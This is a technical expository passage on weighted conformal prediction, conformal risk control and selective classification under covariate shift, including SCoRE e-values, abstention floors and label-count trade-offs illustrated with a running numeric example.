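Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's output into a prediction set. The user chooses a nonconformity score $V(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to $y$. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most a cutoff. With $n$ calibration examples from the same distribution as the new input, the cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest calibration score. The true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the set coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least $1-\alpha$.

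Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving each score a share of the total weight in proportion to its density ratio. For a test input $x$, the shares are

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

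The test input has share $p_{n+1}$ of the weight. Its label is unknown, so the method sets its score to infinity. The cutoff is the smallest value such that the scores at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight.

To see why this works, suppose you see all $n+1$ labeled examples but don't know which one is the test example. If it is example $i$, the joint density of the data is the product of the source densities times $w(x_i)$. The probability that example $i$ is the test example is therefore its share of the total weight. This makes the test score a random draw from the weighted scores, so it lies at or below their $1-\alpha$ quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Replacing the unknown test score with infinity can only raise this cutoff, so the guarantee still holds.

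The cutoff differs between inputs because its calculation includes the test input's own weight. If this weight is more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, the cutoff is infinite and the set contains every label. At $\alpha = 7\%$ in the running example, this happens when the calibration weights add up to less than about 40 for a hard question, which has weight 3, or less than about 7 for an easy question, which has weight 0.5. The method does not need a bound on the ratios, and the user only has to know them up to a constant factor, which cancels.

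Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test inputs to create a shift with known ratios and aimed for 90% set coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted prediction intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average, and weighted ones 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting. Unweighted intervals on unshifted data varied about as much when they cut the calibration sample to the same effective size, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

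### Answering when the set holds one label

Prediction sets suggest a simple selective classifier, which answers when the set contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise. Every wrong answer is then a set that missed the true label, so wrong answers make up at most $\alpha$ of all inputs. But selective risk divides by coverage, which leaves only

$$R_{\text{target}} \le \frac{\alpha}{\text{coverage}}.$$

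Suppose $\alpha = 7\%$ and 40% of inputs get a one-label set. If all the misses fall among those inputs, 17.5% of the answers are wrong while set coverage is exactly 93%. If only 10% of inputs get a one-label set, up to 70% of the answers could be wrong. Set coverage doesn't show whether the misses fall on one-label sets or on larger or empty ones.

Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ does not easily fix this. A selective risk of 7% at 40% coverage would require sets that miss only 2.8% of the time. Those sets are larger, so fewer of them contain a single label and coverage falls, which lowers the required miss rate again. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) therefore treats error control among answered inputs as a separate problem.

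### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from missed labels to any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold becomes more cautious. For losses $L_i(\theta)$ between 0 and 1, where a higher $\theta$ is more cautious, they choose

$$\hat\theta = \inf\left\{\theta : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\theta) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

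The added 1 is the largest loss the test example could have. The proof compares $\hat\theta$ with $\theta'$, the threshold the user would choose if the test example's losses were known. Since the rule counts that example's loss as 1, $\hat\theta$ is at least as strict as $\theta'$, and the test loss at $\hat\theta$ is no higher than at $\theta'$. The choice of $\theta'$ does not depend on which of the $n+1$ examples is the test example, so the expected test loss at $\theta'$ is the average over all of them, which is at most $\alpha$.

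Under covariate shift with known ratios, the rule becomes

$$\hat\theta(x) = \inf\left\{\theta : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,L_i(\theta) + w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

Weighted conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label.

A selective classifier can use this rule directly for the loss "answered and wrong", which never increases as the threshold rises. The rule then limits wrong answers as a fraction of all inputs. Limiting them as a fraction of answers requires a different loss that assigns a loss of $\alpha$ to each abstention, like the transformed loss Almeida and colleagues used. Like the linear form, this loss can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so the proof's comparison of $\hat\theta$ with $\theta'$ no longer limits the test loss.

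Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest repairing losses of this kind by replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. This repair is useless for selective risk. A correct answer would always count as $\alpha$, because the classifier would abstain on it at some stricter threshold. The average would then be at least $\alpha$, and the added 1 would always push it above $\alpha$, so the classifier would never answer.

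### Bounds for losses that can rise and fall

Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss is not monotone. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyze an artificial case in which the loss at every threshold but the last is random, either 0 or 1, and independent of the others. Suppose the loss is 1 with 20% probability at each of these thresholds and always 0 at the last, and the user has 100 calibration examples and a 10% risk level. Each bad threshold then has only a 0.23% chance of looking acceptable on the calibration data, but the rule deploys the first one that does. The expected loss is about 4% with 100 bad thresholds and about 18% with 1,000.

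For losses between 0 and 1 on a fixed list of $m$ thresholds, they prove that the expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$D(m,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

With 100 thresholds, this excess is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration examples, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.56 for 100,000. They also construct distributions on which the excess is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so a better proof could not remove it for this rule. A user can compensate by setting the target to $\alpha - D$, if the strictest threshold has an expected loss of at most $\alpha - D$.

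Their version for known density ratios multiplies the excess by the ratio bound $B$, and also requires the strictest threshold's loss to be below the limit by some margin. This condition is harder to meet for selective risk because answering nothing has a loss of exactly $\alpha$. The list must therefore end with a threshold that answers some inputs and has a loss well below the limit. In the running example, the strict threshold's average loss is 1.28 percentage points below the limit. With $B = 3$ and only these two thresholds on the list, it takes more than 70,000 labels to bring the excess below 1.28 points.

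This is about 50 times as many as rejection sampling needed for a stronger guarantee, mainly because the bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the losses and not their variance. Aldirawi and colleagues give tighter bounds for losses with low variance.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes a different approach, based on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed. Let $K$ be the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking of confidence scores. The expected loss then exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

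$$\frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

If the confidence score ranks inputs well, the error rate crosses $\alpha$ cleanly and $K$ should be small. With 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 7\%$ and an average $K$ of 5, the excess is 0.93 percentage points. Angelopoulos states the same excess for the error rate among answers, but converting the loss back to that rate requires dividing by coverage, which raises the excess to 1.4 points at 66% coverage. The user must estimate $\mathbb{E}[K]$, for instance by resampling the calibration data. The result holds only when calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

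### Two kinds of deployment risk

Bai and Jin avoid searching for a fixed threshold that is safe on average. Their method, SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), decides for each target input whether to answer, and it accepts any loss between 0 and 1. It can control either of two quantities. Write $\psi_j = 1$ if the classifier answers input $j$ and 0 otherwise, with $L_j$ for the loss on that input. For a batch of $m$ inputs,

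$$\text{MDR} = \mathbb{E}[L_j\,\psi_j], \qquad \text{SDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^m L_j\,\psi_j}{\max\{1, \sum_{j=1}^m \psi_j\}}\right].$$

The marginal deployment risk (MDR) spreads the losses over all inputs, and the selective deployment risk (SDR) averages them over the answers in a batch. On the target in the running example, the loose threshold satisfies a 7% limit on marginal risk but not on selective risk:

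| Rule | Wrong answers among all inputs | Wrong answers among answered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Loose threshold | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| Strict threshold | 1.5% | 3.8% |

A limit on marginal risk suits users who can tolerate a fixed rate of errors across all questions, such as a support team that can correct seven wrong answers for every hundred questions it receives. A classifier that answers few questions can meet this limit even if most of its answers are wrong, so someone who has to rely on each answer needs a limit on selective risk.

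Selective deployment risk is close to selective risk as defined earlier when batches are large, but it can be much lower when they are small, because a batch with no answers counts as zero risk. If a system answers in only one batch out of ten and gets half of those answers wrong, its selective deployment risk is 5%. When each batch has one input, the two deployment risks are the same.

### SCoRE's e-values and decision rules

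SCoRE computes a nonnegative number $e_j$ for each target input such that

$$\mathbb{E}[L_j\, e_j] \le 1.$$

Bai and Jin call this a risk-adjusted e-value. A large value is evidence that the loss on the input is small, because large values combined with large losses would raise the expectation above one.

The classifier controls marginal risk by answering when $e_j \ge 1/\alpha$. Whenever it answers, $\alpha e_j$ is at least 1, so $L_j\psi_j \le \alpha L_j e_j$. Taking expectations gives a marginal risk of at most $\alpha$.

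For selective risk, SCoRE looks for the largest number $k$ such that at least $k$ inputs in the batch have e-values of $m/(\alpha k)$ or more, and answers those inputs. If it finds none, it abstains on the whole batch. Each answered input has $\alpha k e_j/m \ge 1$, so

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^m L_j\,\psi_j \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m L_j\,e_j.$$

The right side has expectation at most $\alpha$. The e-values may depend on one another in any way, which matters because they are all computed from the same calibration sample.

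The e-values themselves use the same idea as weighted conformal prediction. Let $S_i$ be 1 if example $i$ passes a threshold, and suppose for now that the test input's loss is known. Number the test example $n+1$, and let $W$ be the total weight of the $n+1$ examples. The e-value is

$$e = \frac{W\,S_{n+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w(X_i)\,L_i\,S_i}.$$

Given the $n+1$ examples but not their order, example $i$ is the test example with probability $w(X_i)/W$. Unless no example that passes has a loss, the expected product of loss and e-value is therefore

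$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \frac{w(X_i)}{W} \cdot \frac{W\,L_i\,S_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(X_j)\,L_j\,S_j} = 1.$$

In practice the test loss is unknown. When losses are only 0 or 1, the user can compute the e-value as if the test loss were 1. This e-value is correct if the loss is 1, and if the loss is 0, the product of loss and e-value is zero whatever the e-value is. For graded losses, SCoRE takes the smallest e-value over all possible test losses.

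The threshold must not depend on which of the $n+1$ examples is the test example. For selective risk with 0/1 losses, SCoRE uses the loosest threshold $\theta$ at which the following estimate is at most $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,L_i\,S_i + w(x_j)\,S_j}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i) + w(x_j)} \;\Big/\; \frac{1 + \sum_{k \ne j} S_k}{m}.$$

The left fraction uses source labels to estimate the share of target inputs that are answered wrongly. The right fraction estimates coverage from the unlabeled target batch. It counts input $j$ as answered regardless of its score, so that the estimate treats all $n+1$ examples alike.

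Bai and Jin prove that, when the density ratios are known, the weighted e-values for both kinds of risk satisfy the required inequality under the target distribution. This holds for any sample size and any confidence score, without assuming a bound on the ratios. If the ratios are estimated, the guarantees hold only in the limit.

Take 1,000 source labels with typical error counts and a batch of 500 target questions, and let the two familiar thresholds be the only candidates. For a hard test question, the calculation is:

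| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted errors in the source sample | 15.2 | 59.4 |
| With the test question's weight of 3 added | 18.2 | 62.4 |
| Divided by the total weight of 1,003 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Fraction of the batch answered | 40% | 66% |
| Estimated selective risk | 4.5% | 9.4% |

SCoRE chooses the strict threshold, where the question has an e-value of $1003/18.2 = 55$ and an easy question has one of 64. It answers all 200 questions above the threshold because each has an e-value of at least $500/(0.07 \times 200) = 36$, the minimum required to answer that many. With the same 1,000 labels, rejection sampling typically certified nothing. In a sample that matches the population, SCoRE would need only about 230 labels to accept the strict threshold.

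Dividing each e-value by an independent random number between 0 and 1 can increase the number of answers, because it never makes an e-value smaller. Bai and Jin prove that the guarantee on selective deployment risk still holds. The decisions then depend partly on chance, as with rejection sampling.

### Conformal selection for right and wrong answers

For losses that are either 0 or 1, SCoRE builds on earlier work by Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*. They select cases whose unknown outcome is likely to be good, such as drug candidates that bind strongly to a target molecule. For a selective classifier, a good outcome is a correct prediction. Apart from random tie-breaking, their weighted p-value can be written as

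$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,L_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\kappa(X_i) \ge \kappa(x)\}}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)}.$$

The p-value $p(x)$ is small when few wrong predictions in the source sample had a confidence score as high as that of $x$. The probability that a prediction is wrong and has $p(x) \le t$ is at most $t$. This bounds the joint probability of the two events, not the error rate among inputs with small p-values. Answering when $p(x) \le \alpha$ therefore controls marginal risk, and it gives the same decisions as SCoRE and as weighted conformal risk control with the loss "answered and wrong".

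Controlling selective risk over a batch requires a correction for multiple tests. The usual choice, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected fraction of errors among selected cases if the p-values have a certain kind of positive dependence. Unweighted conformal p-values have this dependence, but Jin and Candès show that weighted ones may not, so the standard proof doesn't apply to them. Their procedure, weighted conformalized selection, sets a separate selection threshold for each test input. It uses auxiliary p-values built so that the input's p-value is independent of them, given the unordered set of calibration examples and the test input. This gives a finite-sample guarantee when the ratios are known.

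SCoRE's contribution is mainly for graded losses, such as the cost of following up a failed drug candidate. Bai and Jin show that, without covariate shift, computing the e-values as if the test loss were 1 reproduces ordinary conformal selection exactly. Minimizing over all test losses between 0 and 1 can never select more cases than this version does. Setting the loss to 1 is therefore the better choice for a user who only counts right and wrong answers.

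### What an average leaves open

SCoRE needed fewer labels in the example because its guarantee allows some calibration samples to give bad results. With 1,000 labels, about 8% of samples contain so few heavily weighted errors that the loose threshold also passes, compared with about 15% with 230 labels. In those cases, 9.0% of the answers are wrong on average, above the 7% limit. The average guarantee still holds because the strict threshold's 3.8% error rate in most other samples keeps the overall average below the limit. A high-probability guarantee with $\delta = 5\%$ would allow the loose threshold in at most 5% of samples.

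When a method uses its whole risk allowance, bad samples are much more common. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that ordinary conformal sets fall short of their nominal coverage in about half of all large calibration samples. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 7\%$, the true miss rate typically differs from 7% by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. Weighting usually widens this spread. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) notes that weighted conformal risk control has the same limitation, since it has no parameter for the failure rate.

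A fixed threshold therefore needs a high-probability guarantee, while an average guarantee suits repeated batches if each batch has fresh calibration data. A hospital that reuses one labeled sample for a year of daily batches is closer to the fixed-threshold case, because an unlucky sample affects every day of the year even though each day's guarantee is valid on its own.

### A high-probability guarantee from one inequality

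For prediction sets, Pournaderi shows that the weighted conformal cutoff can also provide a high-probability guarantee if the user aims for slightly higher coverage, by taking the weighted quantile at level $1-\alpha+\gamma$ instead of $1-\alpha$. This quantile leaves out the test input's own weight, so the same cutoff applies to every input.

Let $q$ be the true $1-\alpha$ quantile of the nonconformity scores on the target. It is unknown, but it does not depend on the calibration sample. If the deployed cutoff misses more than $\alpha$ of the true labels, it must lie below $q$. At least $1-\alpha+\gamma$ of the calibration weight lies at or below the cutoff, and therefore below $q$:

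$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_i < q\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)} \ge 1-\alpha+\gamma.$$

Multiplying by the denominator and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{V_i < q\} - (1-\alpha+\gamma)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

The terms of this sum are independent, lie in a range of width $B$, and have a mean of at most $-\gamma$, because at most $1-\alpha$ of the target scores are below $q$. The deployed set can therefore fall short only if an average of bounded terms exceeds its mean by at least $\gamma$. By Hoeffding's inequality,

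$$\Pr\{\text{miss rate} > \alpha\} \le \exp\left(-\frac{2n\gamma^2}{B^2}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ gives $\gamma = B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With $B = 3$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 10,000 calibration examples, $\gamma$ is 3.7 percentage points, so a user who wants 93% set coverage should aim for 96.7%. The proof needs no correction for choosing the cutoff from the data, because every cutoff that is too low lies on the same side of the fixed point $q$. Fixed-order testing uses a similar idea when it considers only the first unsafe threshold in the list.

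If $\gamma$ reaches $\alpha$, the sets must contain every label. With $B = 4$ and $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality needs about 9,600 calibration examples to avoid this. Pournaderi also derives a bound from Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance and needs about 1,100 examples, and sharper versions that use finer measures of the shift than $B$.

This result is about prediction sets, and high set coverage does not limit the error rate among one-label sets. The same reasoning would work for marginal deployment risk, because that risk can only fall as the threshold rises, but it does not work for selective risk, because unsafe thresholds can lie on both sides of a safe one.

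## What the guarantee costs in coverage and data

In the running example, the user certifies the strict threshold and the classifier leaves 60% of the target questions unanswered. Some of this abstention would remain even with unlimited labels, because the model makes too many mistakes on the target and its confidence score does not single them out. The rest comes from having limited data. A weighted source label usually gives less information about the target than a target label does, so the user needs more of them, and may need far more if they also require a minimum coverage.

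### The abstention floor

Write $\mu$ for the error rate without abstention, which is 21.2% on the target. Every wrong prediction falls either on an answered input or on an input where the classifier abstains. If coverage is $\phi$ and selective risk is at most $\alpha$, wrong answers make up at most $\alpha\phi$ of all inputs. The remaining wrong predictions cannot outnumber the abstentions, which make up $1-\phi$. Therefore

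$$\mu \le \alpha\phi + (1-\phi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-\phi \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the example, the classifier must abstain on at least $(21.2-7)/93 = 15.3\%$ of target questions, compared with at least 5.8% of source questions. These minimums follow from counting alone, so no confidence score or calibration method can lower them.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this floor before any calibration. The examples use open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and a 10% risk level. For finding names in news text, the largest model had an error of 24% and a floor of 15.6%, while the smallest had an error of 42% and a floor of 35.6%. Averaged over the five smaller models, the floor was 26% on multiple-choice humanities questions and 78% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that these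 models got wrong 80% of the time. Under covariate shift, the user can estimate the target's $\mu$ by weighting the errors in the source sample.

Kotte also tightens the floor for graded losses. If no loss exceeds $M$, then $M$ replaces the 1 in the denominator. For example, if every output has a loss of exactly 0.2 and the limit is 0.07, the ordinary floor is 14% and the tighter one is 100%. The tighter floor is correct because no output has a lower loss. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, $M$ is 1 and the two floors are the same.

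Inputs that never occur in the source raise the minimum abstention rate further, because a guarantee must hold even if the model gets every one of them wrong. *Certify or Refuse* proves a bound that in effect counts all such inputs as errors. If they make up 10% of the target and the user sets a 7% limit on the error rate among accepted inputs, the classifier must abstain on at least $(10-7)/93 = 3.2\%$ of inputs, even if the model is perfect on everything else.

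### Why actual abstention is higher

To reach the floor, the classifier would have to abstain only on predictions that are wrong. A confidence score cannot separate right from wrong that cleanly. The two thresholds of the example divide the target questions into three bands:

| Confidence | Share of target | Error rate | Effect on the error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 40% | 3.8% | +1.28 points |
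| Between the thresholds | 26% | 17.0% | −2.60 points |
| Below the loose threshold | 34% | 44.9% | −12.88 points |

The last column compares the errors in each band with the 7% that the limit allows. Answering the top band leaves 1.28 percentage points of allowed error unused. Each further point of coverage from the middle band uses 0.10 of those points, because that band's error rate is 10 points above the limit. If errors are spread evenly through the middle band, the classifier can answer another 12.8% of the questions before reaching the limit, which brings its maximum coverage to 52.8%.

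The 60% abstention at the strict threshold thus has three parts. The floor accounts for 15.3 percentage points. Imperfect ranking accounts for another 31.9, since even the best threshold on this score leaves 47.2% unanswered. The last 12.8 points come from testing only two thresholds. A finer list would recover most of them with little downside under fixed-order testing.

Better ranking could recover some of the 31.9 points. In the middle band, the model gets 11% of the easy questions and about 20% of the hard ones wrong. A score that also used question type would rank the easy ones first, raising the highest possible coverage from 52.8% to 55.6%. However, even a score equal to the exact probability of an error on every input would not reach the floor if some outcomes remained uncertain. For example, abstaining on a question with a 45% chance of a wrong answer also gives up a 55% chance of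 a right one.

### Likelihood-ratio selectors

Heng and Soh (2025) try to improve the ranking in *Know When to Abstain*. They treat abstention as a hypothesis test of whether the prediction is correct. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is an input's density among correctly classified inputs divided by its density among misclassified ones. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

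This ratio is unrelated to the density ratio $w$. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the prediction on $x$ is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} = \frac{1-\eta(x)}{\eta(x)} \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The ratio therefore ranks inputs by their probability of error. Under covariate shift, $\eta(x)$ is the same in both domains and only the constant $\mu$ changes, so the ideal ranking on the source is also ideal on the target. In practice, a score only approximates this ranking and is fitted to source data, so it may poorly rank the kinds of input that were rare in that data.

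Heng and Soh approximate the ratio by comparing an input's distance to training examples the model classified correctly with its distance to those it misclassified. One version assumes the network's internal features follow normal distributions. Another uses nearest neighbors and is optimal only in the limit of large samples. Their best scores also include the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs.

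Heng and Soh measured the average selective risk over all coverage levels, using an image classifier on ImageNet and six variants such as sketches and corrupted photographs. The average was 8.4% when they ranked by the largest softmax output and 5.0% when they combined nearest neighbors with the output gap. Most of the improvement came from the output gap, which gave 5.7% alone. On product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, the best combination reduced the average from 13.9% to 13.6%. The datasets vary in appearance but keep the same set of classes, and Heng and Soh did not check that the distribution of labels given the input stayed the same.

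A better ranking does not itself provide a risk guarantee, so the user still has to calibrate a threshold on data not used to fit the score. Better ranking also does not always lead to more certified thresholds. Kotte combined several confidence scores, which improved the ranking slightly but did not enlarge the set of configurations he could certify.

### How much a shift shrinks the sample

Even if a threshold is safe, the user needs enough labels to certify it. The ratio bound $B$ is the simplest measure of how a shift affects the number of labels needed, since rejection sampling keeps $n/B$ of $n$ source labels, or $n/3$ in the example.

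Weighting keeps every label, but examples with large weights dominate the result. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)^2]}.$$

The mean squared ratio in the denominator equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example it is $0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2 = 2$, so weighting leaves the equivalent of $n/2$ labels. The mean squared ratio can never exceed $B$, and it equals $B$ when the ratio is always either 0 or $B$. In that case the target is the source distribution restricted to one region, and source labels outside that region are irrelevant.

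The effective sample size includes inputs on which the classifier abstains, although these have no effect on selective risk. *Certify or Refuse* instead uses the second moment over answered inputs only, and compares it with the squared target coverage:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)^2 S]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,S]\right)^2} = \frac{0.50}{0.40^2} = 3.1$$

at the strict threshold. This looks worse than the 2 for the whole sample, but it measures something else. Among $n$ labeled target questions, the classifier would answer $n/2.5$, because coverage is 40%. The weighted source sample is worth $n/3.1$ answers. The shift itself therefore costs only a factor of 1.25 here, because the strict threshold accepts mostly easy questions, which have small weights.

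Even this measure ignores where the errors are. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, show that the variance of a weighted risk estimate depends on the squared loss multiplied by the weight, averaged over the target. Inputs with large weights therefore do the most damage when the model gets them wrong. For the linear form of selective risk, the corresponding formula is

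$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[\bigl(w(X)\,S(L-\alpha)\bigr)^2\right] = (1-2\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[w(X)\,S L] + \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[w(X)\,S].$$

The first term contains only wrong answers and makes up 92% of the total at the strict threshold. When $\alpha$ is small, the shift therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly the average density ratio among the wrong answers. This ratio is 2.1 here because 63% of the wrong answers on the target are to hard questions. A weighted source label is therefore worth about half a target label, which is close to the estimate from the ordinary effective sample size.

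The variance alone does not determine how many labels a valid test needs. For the strict threshold, with $\alpha = 7\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the comparison is:

| Labels used | Needed under a normal approximation | Needed for a finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels, if there were any | 250 | 470 |
| Weighted source labels | 490 | 2,600 |
| Source labels with rejection sampling | 740 | 1,400 |

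The first column uses the linear form, which varies less than the transformed loss behind the earlier figure of 590. The second column uses the exact binomial test for target labels and rejection sampling, and the betting test for weighted labels. Weighting does better than rejection sampling when judged by variance, but worse when a finite-sample guarantee is required. Effective sample size is therefore a poor guide for choosing between them.

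It also doesn't measure skewness. Kouw and Loog drew 10,000 small samples from a source with less spread than the target. The weighted estimate was correct on average, but most samples underestimated the target risk and a few greatly overestimated it. With only two examples per sample, underestimates were about twice as common as overestimates. The imbalance nearly disappeared with 32 or more examples per sample, but that problem had only one input variable and no abstention. At the strict threshold in the running example, about 55% of samples of 500 labels would still underestimate the rate of wrong answers.

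### Pournaderi's tail average

Pournaderi studies a shift for which $B$ is very misleading. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, and the two populations are otherwise the same. The density ratio is 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. Rejection sampling would discard 95% of the labels because of this small subgroup.

Pournaderi's results concern prediction sets, so the errors are missed labels, and the variance again depends mainly on the density ratios at these misses. The user doesn't know in advance where the misses will fall, so Pournaderi assumes the worst case, in which they all fall on the inputs with the largest ratios. If the sets may miss a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels, this worst case depends on the average ratio over the fraction $\alpha$ of the target distribution where the ratio is highest. In the subgroup case with $\alpha = 5\%$, the subgroup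 makes up only about a fifth of that 5%, and the average ratio over the 5% is 5.2.

For 10,000 source labels, the three measures give:

| Measure | Subgroup case | Labels left | Running example | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound $B$ | 21 | 480 | 3 | 3,300 |
| Tail average | 5.2 | 1,900 | 3 | 3,300 |
| Mean squared ratio | 1.2 | 8,300 | 2 | 5,000 |

The tail average does not help in the running example, because hard questions make up 60% of the target, more than enough to fill a 7% tail. It helps when large ratios are confined to a part of the target smaller than the error rate the user tolerates.

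With 10,000 labels and $\delta = 5\%$, a user who wants 95% set coverage in the subgroup case has to aim for about 96.2%. A user who knew only $B$ would have to aim for 97.5% under the same formula. The largest ratio still appears in the formula, but only in a term that shrinks faster as the sample grows.

Deliberately capping the known ratios can reduce the margin further, but it adds a bias that the user can calculate. In the subgroup case, capping every ratio at 0.99 amounts to ignoring the shift, which can add at most about 1 percentage point to the miss rate. This lowers the total margin from 2.8 to 2.1 points with 2,000 labels, but raises it from 1.2 to 1.5 points with 10,000. Before seeing any labels, the user can decide whether to cap. Capping also makes rejection sampling discard far fewer examples.

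### A lower bound on the price of a shift

A better method might conceivably avoid these costs. Pournaderi proves that some of the cost is unavoidable for any rule that applies one threshold to all inputs, even if the rule knows the density ratios exactly and uses random numbers. For any shift with mean squared ratio $K^2$, and a large enough sample, there is a distribution of scores on which the true miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at least

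$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{K^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1/4. A rule that satisfies a high-probability guarantee must keep misses below the limit in most samples, so on some distribution it has to be too cautious by at least this amount in a sizable share of samples.

The proof compares two distributions of the nonconformity score that are hard to tell apart. Pournaderi gets the second from the first by moving a little probability from just below the correct cutoff to just above it, with more moved at inputs with larger density ratios. These inputs are common in the target but rare in the source, so the miss rate on the target changes noticeably while the source data barely change. This is why the mean squared ratio appears in the bound.

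When the ratio is always 0 or $B$, the mean squared ratio equals $B$, and no threshold rule can avoid the reduction in sample size from $n$ to $n/B$ that rejection sampling causes. For other shifts, the lower bound, which depends on the mean squared ratio, does not match the guarantee, which depends on the tail average. If the misses fall where the ratios are highest, the tail average describes the weighted quantile exactly in large samples, but Pournaderi leaves open whether another method could do better in that case.

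The constant in the lower bound is small. In the subgroup case with 10,000 labels, the unavoidable error is 0.04 percentage points, about 30 times smaller than the 1.2-point margin that the guarantee requires. The bound shows how the unavoidable error grows with the shift, but it is little help in choosing a sample size. It also concerns missed labels in prediction sets, so it does not directly limit what a selective classifier can achieve.

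### Promising a minimum coverage as well

A risk guarantee alone does not ensure any minimum coverage. A procedure could satisfy it by always setting a threshold so strict that the classifier answers only one question in a thousand, provided those answers are accurate. Such a classifier would be useless to an operator who planned for it to handle half of all requests.

Unlabeled target inputs show the coverage of any threshold, so the operator would notice this problem before deployment, but only after paying for the labels. *Certify or Refuse* analyzes how much data it takes to certify both a selective risk of at most $\alpha$ and a coverage of at least $\beta$, the coverage floor. A procedure that cannot certify both for the same threshold must refuse.

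In the running example, suppose the user needs 35% coverage, tests only the strict threshold, and splits $\delta$ equally between the risk and coverage guarantees. Rejection sampling needs roughly 1,900 labels instead of 1,400 because the risk test has a smaller allowed failure probability. The coverage test needs roughly 370 unlabeled target questions to show that the true coverage of 40% is above 35%. These two thresholds cannot meet a 45% coverage floor, since the loose one exceeds the risk limit. A finer list of thresholds makes that floor possible but requires more data.

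### The frontier and the slack

*Certify or Refuse* describes the difficulty by how close the floor is to the highest coverage that meets the risk limit. Sort the target inputs from the lowest probability of error to the highest, and let $\eta^*(u)$ be the error probability at position $u$. The error budget left after answering the safest fraction $c$ is

$$\Gamma(c) = \alpha c - \int_0^c \eta^*(u)\,du.$$

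The frontier $\beta^*$ is the largest coverage at which this budget is not negative. If the three confidence bands are the only information available, the frontier in the example is the 52.8% calculated earlier. Above it, no rule based on this information meets both requirements, so a valid procedure can certify a rule with probability at most $\delta$, however much data it has. A fixed list of thresholds has its own frontier, which may be lower. For the strict and loose thresholds, it is 40%.

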